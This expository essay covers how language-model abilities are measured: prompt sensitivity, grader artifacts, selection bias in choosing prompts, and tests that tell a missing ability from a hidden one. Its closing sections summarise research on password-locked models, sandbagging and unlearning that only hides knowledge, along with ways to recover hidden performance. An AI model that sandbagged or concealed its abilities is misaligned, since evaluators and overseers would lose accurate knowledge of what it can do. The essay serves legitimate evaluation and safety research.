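Prompts often include worked examples, which can teach a model more than their author intended. In 2020 Kevin Lacker found that GPT-3 answered absurd questions without objecting. For example, it answered that a blade of grass has one eye. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that GPT-3 was continuing the text with what the AI in the conversation would probably say, whether or not it was right. Cammarata wrote a new prompt describing a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples, after which GPT-3 began to flag nonsense.

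The blog post *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* tested a version of the prompt with more examples at temperature 0. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of the seven sensible questions it rejected had answers it couldn't have known, such as what the questioner had in a pocket.

GPT-3's mistakes reflected what it had picked up from the examples in the prompt. Both examples beginning with "How" were nonsense questions, and GPT-3 rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works. It answered correctly once the prompt included two sensible "How" questions. The post then scored that group of questions as 10 out of 10 instead of 9, although it had used one of them to repair the prompt.

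The tally of 36 also leaves out eight sensible questions written to resemble the nonsense examples. GPT-3 rejected six of these, including "Where do people learn to play piano?" Some were second or third tries at a topic it had just rejected, so they overstate the problem, but including all eight would lower the acceptance rate from 81% to 70%. Both error rates matter because a model that answered "yo be real" to every question would flag all the nonsense but also reject every sensible question.

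Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He tested this with his own version of the "yo be real" prompt, which also allowed the reply "I don't know". GPT-3 classified two questions as nonsense: whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, and whether any Dutch landscape paintings are within a mile of a hot dog stand. It output "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

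Davis judged GPT-3 better than chance but certainly not reliable, and cautioned that the sample was very small. He used a different prompt from Cammarata's, so his results don't give an error rate for Cammarata's prompt, but the 2020 tests had already found the same weakness. Results with the new prompt support the claim that GPT-3 could tell many nonsense questions from sensible ones, though the rejected questions are evidence against its doing so reliably.

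### When the grader causes the difference

A model can also give an equally good answer in a different form, which the grader then marks wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that this explains much of the sensitivity to prompts that earlier researchers reported. They tried 12 prompt templates on seven models. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science exam, they first scored the open models with a common method, comparing the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they instead had the model write out its answer and another language model judge whether it matched the correct one, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points and average accuracy was 90%.

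This comparison changes both how the model answers and how it is graded, because the first method never lets the model write anything. It shows that Gemma-2 could answer the questions under all 12 templates, although the probabilities it gave to the options did vary. The grader doesn't always need to be a language model. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the language model's.

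Karmakar and Chatterjee found such a fault in their own software. Their program marked an answer correct only if the response, or its last line, began with the right letter. Models that reasoned first usually put the letter somewhere inside a sentence. The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge without reasoning, then accuracy with written reasoning under three ways of scoring the same responses.

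| Model | No reasoning | Original rule | Search for the stated answer | Model picks a letter after its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1% | 9.8% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 84.2% | 18.0% | 84.8% | 86.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 19.8% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3% | 12.8% | 74.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.7% | 10.4% | 71.0% | 89.6% |

Under the original rule, all five models scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing, which is itself a sign of a format problem.

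The largest spread in their study may have a similar cause. The accuracy of a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 varied by 92 points across prompts on the film reviews. This model reasons before it answers, but the researchers allowed only 32 tokens per answer, so it may often have reached the limit before answering.

Better grading doesn't remove all the variation, however. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Gemma-2 got 48% of the questions right with some templates and wrong with others. Its average accuracy hardly changed between templates because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

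The 48% is the gap between pass@12 and pass^12 when each of the 12 attempts uses a different prompt. All the answers were generated at temperature 0, so rewording the prompt had much the same effect as drawing another sample. Some of the correct answers to the questions in this gap were probably guesses, since GPQA-Diamond offers only four options per question.

### How much prompts matter for recent models

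The strongest recent models seem much less sensitive to the prompt. Ku found that GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% on 1,037 law school admission questions with all three prompts, which ranged from a bare question to detailed instructions for an expert test-taker. A better prompt could hardly have raised scores this close to 100%, though a bad one could still have lowered them. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) measured how often models reached the same decision under different prompts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947, while weaker open models often changed their decisions.

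Size alone doesn't explain this. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relationship between size and prompt sensitivity among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports that in the older Llama-2 family, the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for the 70B model (16 points) than for the 7B model (13 points).

Small tests can also make a prompt look more important than it is. On a single exam of 77 questions, an 8B model in Ku's study scored 53% with one prompt and 70% with another. On the larger set, its scores were all between 61.7% and 63.2%, and the prompts ranked in a different order.

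### Asking for a judgement or reading the probabilities

Sometimes a researcher can test a model without asking it a question. The experiment with "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" comes from *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023). In another example from the paper, a researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects can give it the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "are" and "is". The researcher can also quote "The keys to the cabinet" in a question and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

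A model that answered the question perfectly would give the same probabilities both times. But answering also requires a separate skill, the ability to report on language, which Hu and Levy call metalinguistic judgement.

Hu and Levy compared two ways of testing a language model, reading the probabilities it assigns to text and asking it for a judgement in a prompt. They tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, decide whether an archer is more likely to release an arrow or an interview, and judge grammar. Each task had three prompts that asked for a judgement. Reading the probabilities generally worked better than asking, or about as well. The models' answers agreed less with the probabilities as the task and prompt moved further from simple word prediction. Comparing two sentences also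 revealed more ability than judging one sentence alone. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted question isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks a particular piece of grammatical knowledge.

The method works best with pairs of sentences that differ in one word, because length and rare words can also make a sentence improbable. It also needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies increasingly withhold. OpenAI removed most of this access for one of its models two days before the paper was accepted. For a claim about reliability, the model's judgements are the right thing to test, because they are what someone receives when they ask it to correct their grammar.

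Reading probabilities made performance look worse in Hua's results, but this doesn't contradict Hu and Levy, because Hua's team read the probabilities of answer options inside a prompt. A letter such as "B" is the right answer only because the prompt assigns it to the correct option, so its probability still depends on whether the model follows the format. The probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" doesn't depend on following an answer format.

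Other researchers asked whether models get a fair chance to understand the task. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen re-examined a finding that language models were worse than people at sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions and practice, but the models had not. When Lampinen gave large models a short prompt, with much less content than the people's training, the models outperformed the people.

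In 2024 Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank applied to language models an idea from child psychology, that a test's extra demands can hide what a child knows. They compared more and less demanding tests of the same abilities, including analogy and grammar. Models scored lower on the more demanding tests, and the difference was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

*LEVANTE-bench* has since found a similar pattern. Telling InternVL to act as an expert raised the 8B version's score on one set of puzzles by 12.7 points but lowered the 2B version's by 20.3. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that a model's size doesn't predict its sensitivity to the prompt. This doesn't directly contradict the pattern, because most of their prompts changed the wording or order without making the test more demanding. But their finding means that a small model's failure can't automatically be blamed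 on the prompt.

### Best, average and worst prompts

A researcher who tries many prompts has to decide which score to report. If $a_j$ is the average accuracy with prompt $j$, the average-prompt score is the mean of the $a_j$, the best-prompt score is the highest and the worst-prompt score is the lowest. The best-prompt score is a best-of-k metric with prompts in place of attempts. As the researcher tries more prompts, the best-prompt score can only rise, just as pass@k rises with more attempts, and the worst-prompt score can only fall, like pass^k.

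Pass@k, however, gives credit for a question if any attempt succeeds, while the best-prompt score uses the same prompt for every question. Choosing the best prompt separately for each question would give a score at least as high:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}a_j\;\le\;\max_j a_j\;\le\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_j p_{ij}$$

The score on the right depends on an oracle, as pass@k does, but it can show whether different prompts lead to correct answers on different questions. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared seven alternative prompt set-ups for checking whether a text supports a claim. The best one led to correct answers on every question that was answered correctly with any of the others, so combining them couldn't help. The original set-up and all seven alternatives gave wrong answers on 49 of the 120 test questions. That is stronger evidence of a missing ability than failure with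 one prompt, although the seven were variations on a single design.

Mizrahi and colleagues collected an average of more than 200 paraphrases of each instruction. On a task that asked for rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place at 74% when each was scored on its best prompt. Their average scores across paraphrases, which are the expected scores for a user who picks a paraphrase at random, were only 17% and 15%. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best-prompt score to developers who will build one fixed prompt into a product, and the average score for judging how well a model handles different wordings.

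### Choosing a prompt and testing it on the same questions

A best-prompt score is too high if the same questions were used to choose the prompt. Suppose 100 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a researcher tests each on 100 questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of 5 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{100}}=0.05$$

Suppose 100 prompts each have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is scored on 100 questions, independently of the others. The scores would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the highest would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 62.5%. The prompt with that score would still get only 50% of new questions right on average. The lowest score would be about 37.5%, so the worst-prompt score is biased downward. The average-prompt score has neither bias because nobody chose a prompt by its score. Real prompts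 tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes the biases smaller than in this example.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it occurs even though the model learns nothing from the questions. The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on a held-out set.

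*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) used software to rewrite prompts, producing 17 new ones. These raised accuracy by an average of 7.9 points on the questions used to guide the rewriting but by 5.2 points on held-out questions, about a third less. A small set of questions can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, two set-ups each got 16 of 24 development questions right, but their scores differed by more than 8 points on the 120 held-out questions.

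*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores rise when the best prompt is chosen and scored on the same questions. It covered mathematics and law questions, using two prompt-search methods and up to eleven open models for each. The reported scores exceeded the paper's reference value by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points, depending on the subject and search method.

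Most of that excess probably isn't selection bias. The reference value is a weighted average over all the shortlisted prompts, and a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight. The reference is therefore close to the average prompt's score, which should be lower than the best prompt's even with unlimited questions. Another of the paper's methods allows a more direct comparison. Repeatedly choosing a prompt on half the questions and scoring it on the other half gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than choosing and scoring on the same questions. In simulations, the excess grew with the number of candidates.

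Choosing the best result from several models and prompts has the same effect. Ku's title refers to a perfect score on the 77-question exam. Eight models took the exam with three prompts each, and 3 of these 24 runs were perfect. One of the three was by Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored 98.7% and 96.1% with the other two prompts. With the prompt that produced its perfect score, it scored 97.2% on the larger set. At 97.2% accuracy, it would have at most an 11% chance of getting all 77 questions right, assuming that the exam is as hard as the larger set and that errors are independent. The perfect scores show that a perfect score is possible, but not that any of these models would get one on the next exam.

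Prompts also complicate comparisons between models, because the best prompt for one may be bad for another. Using the expert prompt in *LEVANTE-bench* would have widened the gap between the two InternVL models by 33 points. *LEVANTE-bench* instead chose, for each task, the prompt whose lowest score across all the models was highest. On four of the six tasks, this was a minimal instruction that asked for the answer in a fixed format. Choosing prompts this way is fairer than using the prompt that suits one model best, but it may understate what the strongest model can do.

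### The Ancient Greek exercise

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan tested how well people can find a good prompt when they can't check the answers. While learning Ancient Greek in April 2026, Filan noticed that Claude Opus 4.6 made mistakes in a fill-in-the-blank exercise from early in the textbook, but could fix them after some prodding. *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026) describes how Filan invited people who knew no Greek to get the right answers out of Opus 4.6, and later offered a prize of $100 and a textbook.

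The mistakes were in the accents, which change with the surrounding words. An acute accent on the last vowel of a word normally becomes a grave accent when another word follows. Some words also gain an accent before "is" or "are", as *nêsos* (νῆσος, "island") does in νῆσός ἐστιν ("it is an island"). Opus 4.6 made some of these changes when filling in the blanks and missed others.

Filan received a little over 20 submissions, and none of those that used Opus 4.6 was right. Most people had asked Claude to check its work, or had generated many answers and asked it to pick the best. Filan's impression was that these methods did worse on average than just giving Claude the exercise with extended thinking on. Claude almost never checked the accents, and it never produced the right form of some words, so picking among its answers couldn't help.

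Yet Opus 4.6 got all the accents right when Filan translated the passage into English and asked it to translate the English back into Greek. Its one error was to leave the Greek word for "not" as οὐκ before an "h" sound, where it should change to οὐχ, much as "a" becomes "an" before a vowel sound in English.

A LessWrong user called "the gears to ascension" later got the right answer from Opus 4.6 with a prompt that stressed how many tokens the model could use and described the grader as maximally strict. Filan gave only partial credit, because the user had been told the answer after an earlier failure. The prompt doesn't seem to have revealed the answer, but someone who knows it can tell which prompts are working and when to stop, which is the oracle's role in pass@k. The same is true of Filan's own prodding.

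Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 just over a week after the challenge began. It failed when Filan first tried it, because a setting that lets it reason before answering was accidentally off. With the setting on, it solved the exercise in one attempt. Filan guessed that the new model was generally more capable, and that it might split Greek text into tokens in a way that made accents easier to handle. The second guess looks unlikely, because a commenter who compared the two models found that they split the Greek in essentially the same way.

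One objection is that the exercise was unfair, because a fill-in-the-blank question might only require inserting the listed words unchanged. If so, Opus 4.6 failed to guess the grader's standard, like the computer-use agents that did better once their instructions stated what the grader would check. Filan replies that other exercises in the book require changing the words, and that Opus 4.6 was already changing some of the accents. Still, nobody seems to have tested a short instruction to adjust the accents, and that instruction would tell participants what they had to discover.

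Under pass@k, the late success supports the claim that Opus 4.6 can succeed at least some of the time, and the earlier failures don't contradict it. Even 20 independent failures with one prompt would only show that $p$ was probably below 14%, and these submissions used different prompts and sometimes many attempts each.

Every eligible submission with Opus 4.6 was wrong, and the people who sent them had no way of knowing. So someone who knew no Greek couldn't rely on the model for this exercise, whatever it could do in other tasks. The model also kept missing the same kind of accent, so small random errors adding up over a long answer don't explain the failures.

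The successful back-translation makes it unlikely that Opus 4.6 failed the exercise for lack of any knowledge of the accents, but it doesn't show that the model could use that knowledge in the exercise. When translating, the model writes continuous Greek, in which the right accents would be familiar from the training text, whereas filling in the blanks requires it to change words supplied in another form. Filan noticed that Opus 4.6 consistently changed the accent on ἀλλά ("but"), a word that nearly always has another word after it. The model may therefore be reproducing familiar phrases instead of applying a rule that it could extend to any word. Asking it to translate sentences containing invented words with stated accents would help to distinguish these two explanations, because those words couldn't have appeared in its training text.

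## Tests that separate a missing ability from an unexpressed one

Filan's exercise left it unclear whether Claude Opus 4.6 had a general rule for accents that it seldom applied, or only a stock of familiar phrases. Similar doubts arise whenever a model rarely succeeds, say on 5% of its attempts at a set of similar problems. It may lack the ability and succeed by luck. It may have the ability but seldom use it under the test's prompt and settings. Or it may have an ability that covers only some cases, such as a method of addition that works only when no digit has to be carried.

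The failure rate is 95% in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A better prompt could make rare successes regular if the model has the ability, but it would not help a model that was guessing. If the model has only a partial ability, the prompt would help only on the problems that ability covers.

### Why a score needs a theory of ability

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, argue that anyone who treats a score as evidence of ability has already assumed a theory of what ability is and how it shows up in a test. The usual theory comes from the study of human exams, where an observed score is a true score plus random error. For language models, Jo and Wilson add a term for the wording of the question:

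$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\epsilon_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the result on question $i$, $\theta_i$ is the model's true accuracy on it, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the wording $x_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. More attempts with the same wording average out the random error but not the effect of the wording. A success rate of 5% could equally come from a true accuracy of 5% with a neutral wording or a true accuracy of 60% with a wording that lowers the success rate by 55 points. More attempts with that wording can't distinguish the two cases.

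To correct for the effects of wording, Jo and Wilson average scores over many natural rewordings of each question, assuming that these effects cancel out. They tried this with seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 model-task combinations, scores on the original questions were systematically higher or lower than scores on the rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points.

Assuming that wording effects cancel out equates ability with performance under a typical wording. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, under which a model has a capability if it performs well under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt isn't. By this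 definition, a model can have an ability even if only one wording in a thousand works and its average over rewordings is close to zero. The tests below use this definition.

### Comparing successes with the chance rate

A likelihood ratio is the probability of the results under one explanation divided by their probability under another. Take the model with 5 right answers in 100 attempts, and suppose that the answer is a whole number from 1 to 1,000. A blind guesser would get exactly 5 right with a probability of about 0.000007%. If the model has some ability, its success probability is unknown. Treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely makes every count from 0 to 100 equally likely too, so 5 successes have a probability of 1/101. The ratio is

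$$\frac{1/101}{\binom{100}{5}(0.001)^5(0.999)^{95}}\approx 145{,}000$$

Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Someone who had put the odds of any ability at 1 to 1,000 should now put them at 145 to 1 in favour. It would be a mistake to use a success probability of 5% for the ability explanation just because that is the observed rate. Doing so would fit the explanation to the data after the fact and raise the ratio to about 2.6 million.

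The ratio depends heavily on the assumed chance rate. If the model can narrow the answer down to 100 candidates before guessing, the chance rate is 1% and the ratio falls from 145,000 to 3.4. With 20 candidates, guessing would produce an average of 5 successes in 100, and the results favour guessing by about 18 to 1. A huge ratio against blind guessing therefore doesn't rule out educated guessing.

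Researchers can sometimes measure a better chance rate. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the code numbers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, from a catalogue of 18,961 concepts. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a code if at least one of 50 samples was right. Someone picking codes at random from the catalogue would meet this standard on about 2 of the 800 terms. The paper's averages imply that the model met it on around 60 (7% or 8%). But models may give well-known codes more often, whatever the term, and some of those answers would be right by accident. Counting how often the model gives ataxia's code in answer to other terms would give a fairer baseline.

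A likelihood ratio against chance can't distinguish a rarely used ability from a partial one, since both produce more successes than guessing. To tell them apart, researchers need to see how the successes are spread over related questions.

### Fresh variants of the question

Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a problem with different numbers, runs the model 10 times on each, and sees 10 successes in 200 attempts. If the model has a general method that it uses 5% of the time, the successes should be scattered across the versions. The chance that all 10 would fall on a single version is less than one in a quadrillion. That result would suggest a partial ability or, if the solved version is the published one, a memorised answer. Scattered successes could come from a rarely used method or from luck, and to tell which, the researcher has to compare the success rate with the rate expected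 by chance.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) popularised this kind of test by turning grade-school word problems into templates. According to a later blog post, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the paper reported that accuracy fell when the numbers changed, and that adding an irrelevant clause could cut accuracy by up to 65%. Many readers took this as proof that language models don't reason.

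Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, did the same for harder contest problems. One problem asks for the area of the region where $||x|-1|+||y|-1|\le 1$, and the template replaces each 1 with a variable $a$. Models tried up to five versions of each problem. The strict score credits a problem only if the model solves every version, while the loose score averages the results across versions. On one contest, the strict scores of six 7B models were on average 48% lower than their scores on the original problems. Yao, Cheng and Tan see drops this large as a sign that some training methods teach superficial tricks.

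Most of that fall comes from how the strict score works. Like pass^k, it penalises any model that sometimes makes mistakes, whether or not it has memorised anything. A model with a 78.6% chance of solving each of five versions would solve all five only 30% of the time. One of the six models, Light-R1-7B-DS, scored 78.6% on the originals and 54.9% on the strict score, but 75.8% on the loose score. The average fall for all six on the loose score was 15%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the largest, from 36.9% to 22.7%, which makes it the best candidate for memorisation. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, solved all the originals and had a strict score of 96.4%, which would be hard to achieve without general methods.

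Variants can also mislead by changing the difficulty. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so a model with a sound method may fail more often. Some changes also require a different method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) made two sets of variants from 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, and the original method still worked only on the first set. Every model did worse on the second set, and many errors came from applying a familiar technique without checking that it still fitted. The models seem to have a partial ability, since they can carry out the technique but can't tell when to use it. However, the problems that need a new method may also be harder.

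Researchers can also delete part of a problem to see whether a model needs that part to answer correctly. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) removed the question from word problems and left only the background. Some models still gave the right answer, with exactly the same reasoning as before. They may have memorized the problems, or they may have guessed the missing question, which the background often makes obvious.

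*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given only part of each problem, answered 58% correctly on MATH-500 and none on the 2025 AIME, which was published later. The AIME is also much harder, which weakens the contrast as evidence of memorisation. In the study of overtraining, the same model solved about 7% of those AIME problems per attempt when given the full text, so zero out of 30 would not be surprising even without any memorisation.

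### The same knowledge in another task

A model that can't produce an answer may still be able to recognise it, use it in a calculation or translate a sentence that depends on it. If the knowledge is absent, the model should perform at chance on every task. If the knowledge is present but the original prompt seldom triggers it, the model should do much better on the same questions in some other task. If the knowledge is partial, the model should fail on the same cases across tasks. Researchers have to compare results question by question, because two tasks can have the same average even when the model succeeds on different questions in each.

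Two earlier findings have this form. Calderon's team found that models could pick out facts they had failed to recall, and Opus 4.6 wrote the right Greek accents when it translated from English. The usual objection is that the second task was easier, or that the options gave the answer away.

The choice of task can also reverse the conclusion about whether a model still has some knowledge. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a model that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, and tried to bring back its knowledge of biology with a specially optimised prompt. The prompt restored almost all of the original accuracy when they graded the model by the answer letter it gave the highest probability, but it helped very little when they graded the text of the answers.

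Changing the task may reveal little more about a strong model than asking it directly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what a model believed about each case from its responses to many questions, then checked how much of this the model revealed when asked for a probability. For the best models, that one answer accounted for more than 90% of the predictive power of the full set of responses. For weak models it accounted for much less, and their inferred beliefs were less coherently related to their actions. So when a weak model does well on one task and badly on another, it may not have a stable belief that either task could reveal.

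### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further. If fine-tuning on a handful of examples raises a model's score on new questions from 5% to 80%, the model may already have had the ability, but the improvement doesn't prove it.

The reasoning behind this is about information. The label of a four-option question carries at most 2 bits, so ten labels carry at most 20. If a model trained on ten labels then answers hundreds of unrelated questions correctly, it can't have got all those answers from the labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measurement:

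$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on the $i$-th example just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is its average loss on new questions after training. With losses in bits, the sum estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the examples. Suppose one model's loss starts at 2 bits, the value for blind guessing among four options, and drops to 0.5 after one example. Its total is 1.5 bits. If another model's loss falls steadily from 2 to 0.5 over 1,000 examples, its total is about 750 bits. Both models end up equally good, but the second had to learn far more from the training data.

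Donoway and colleagues explain why one example can improve a model's performance so much. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example shows which kind of answer the task calls for, and the model can already produce that answer.

Two related papers tested the idea on real models. *Bits That Count* reports that bringing out existing abilities takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching new ones to a comparable level. Its controlled experiments link the difference to what the model knew beforehand. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, which is enough to select a way of answering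 but not to store much knowledge of a subject.

Fast learning doesn't prove that the ability was latent, because a model may learn a simple rule or an answer format from scratch with only a few examples. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself so that early gains in format aren't mistaken for ability.

Test questions can also share accidental patterns with the training examples. Feng and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions about invented authors. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before the questions existed, so it couldn't have known the answers. Training it on 100 to 500 of the questions still significantly improved its accuracy on the others. Some of the gain may come from having seen the same author in training, since the set has ten questions per author. Either way, the model learned something in training that a careless tester would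 have mistaken for latent knowledge.

A quick gain may also come from memorization rather than an unexpressed ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves on MATH-500 even when it is trained by reinforcement learning with random rewards. These rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the improvement must draw on something the model already had. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this was memory of the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the model a great deal, while random and wrong rewards barely helped.

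The best safeguard is to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on English Wikipedia. They left the articles on biology and neighbouring subjects out of some models' training data, and put another model through unlearning after it had learned biology. They then trained all the models on biology and counted how much text each needed to reach the same loss. The model that had gone through unlearning needed 13 million tokens, and the models trained without the articles needed 92 million. This difference is strong evidence that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge, whereas the figure of 13 million would be impossible to interpret on its own. A fair comparison needs a second model that is the same in every other respect, and few people can afford to train one to match a leading model.

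A less demanding test compares facts within one model. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained Llama on all 800 medical codes and recorded when it first got each one right. Codes it had produced at least once in 50 samples before training took an average of 2.9 passes through the data, and the others took 11.4. The difference remained after they allowed for how often the terms and codes appear in medical literature. But by the end of training, the model had also learned about 70% of the codes it had never produced beforehand. Eventually learning a fact from the training data is therefore very weak evidence that the model already knew it, and only the speed of learning is informative.

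A model may still have an ability even if further training brings it out slowly or not at all. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), a model recovered unlearned answers after training on text about other people in the same format, but not after training on text about the same people in a different format. The text about other people didn't contain the answers, so the model must still have had them. A tester who tried only the text about the same people would have missed this.

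Optimised prompts raise the same problem as fine-tuning, because they can add information. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than is needed to store the answers to 55% of a 1,300-question biology test. A prompt could therefore contain those answers, but the calculation doesn't explain how they would get there when the tester optimises the prompt on fewer than ten questions. In their demonstration, Feng and colleagues trained a model on the test answers and used it to optimise a prompt, which raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have passed on some of the answers, or it may only have helped the model use what it already knew.

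### Changing the model's activations

None of the tests so far look inside the model. Researchers with access to its activations can change what it appears to represent and see whether its answers change as predicted.

*Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) defines competence by whether a model's answers depend on the properties that matter for the task. For example, the choice between "is" and "are" should depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, and not on any phrase between the subject and the verb. Davies and colleagues train a probe to predict such a property from the model's activations, then alter the activations just enough for the probe to predict the opposite value. A competent model should switch its verb when they change the number of the subject in this way, and keep it when they change something irrelevant. They measure competence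 by how closely the model's answers under such changes match those of a correct account of the task. They applied the method to two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, and 14 kinds of relation between words, such as membership in a category (a laser is a device).

If a model is only guessing, no change of this kind should systematically improve its answers. If it has the ability but seldom uses it, the right change should make it succeed often across the whole range of questions. If it has only part of the ability, it should succeed often only on the questions that part covers.

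Interventions can miss an ability the model has or appear to reveal one it lacks. Davies and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed information from BERT's early layers and the model recovered it in later ones. An intervention that has no effect may therefore have missed where the model stores the information. One that succeeds may have supplied the answer itself, especially if the researchers copied the new activations from a run in which the model already had the answer. Testing random changes of the same size helps to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have had the same effect. Copying activations from a different question, as Shi's team did, helps to show that the effect depends on the particular fact.

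### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

When an ordinary model fails a task, nobody knows for certain whether it lacks the ability or just isn't expressing it, so it is hard to tell how well a test separates the two. To avoid this problem, Greenblatt and colleagues hid abilities on purpose, by training models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities without the password.

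A single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single letter carries so little information. When the researchers had locked both mathematics and coding, demonstrations from one could unlock the other, even with different passwords. This is the clearest evidence that such training reveals existing abilities, since a solved mathematics problem can't teach a model to program.

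Training the locked model on poor demonstrations worked less well. When the answers came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than it could with the password. This matters when testing for abilities that no available expert has, because nobody could write good demonstrations of them.

Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, recovered most of the hidden ability in coding. It did worse on mathematics, where a model that imitated a very weak one almost never produced a correct answer to reinforce. When the locked model produced random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, although the experiment's design ensured that the model had the ability. If reinforcement learning fails to recover an ability, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

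Password locks may be easier to undo than natural obstacles. In a toy task, models that learned the lock from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that learned it through later fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues consider their models a poor fit for testing prompts because they did not try to make the locks resist clever prompting. Their recovery rates therefore apply only to training methods.

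Later researchers built on this work, mostly to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) lists Hofstätter and colleagues (*The Elicitation Game*, 2025) among those who built password-locked models and used training to recover the hidden abilities. It also notes that probes for detecting deception work differently across models and generalise poorly from one kind of deception to another.

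*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) recovers hidden abilities without training, by changing the activations of a few selected circuits to match an honest reference. Across eleven password-locked models, this recovered 90% to 101% of the hidden performance on held-out questions. A random change recovered none, so the lock probably doesn't break under just any disturbance. With a naturally occurring failure, though, a tester may have no honest reference to match.

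Every locked model in these experiments has the ability, so the experiments can show how often a test detects an ability that is present, but not how often it reports one that is absent. A test that always gave the verdict "latent" would get a perfect score. To measure false alarms, researchers need to run the same tests on models that lack the ability, as Feng's team did with the invented authors and Shilov's team did with biology.

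### When nobody has an answer key

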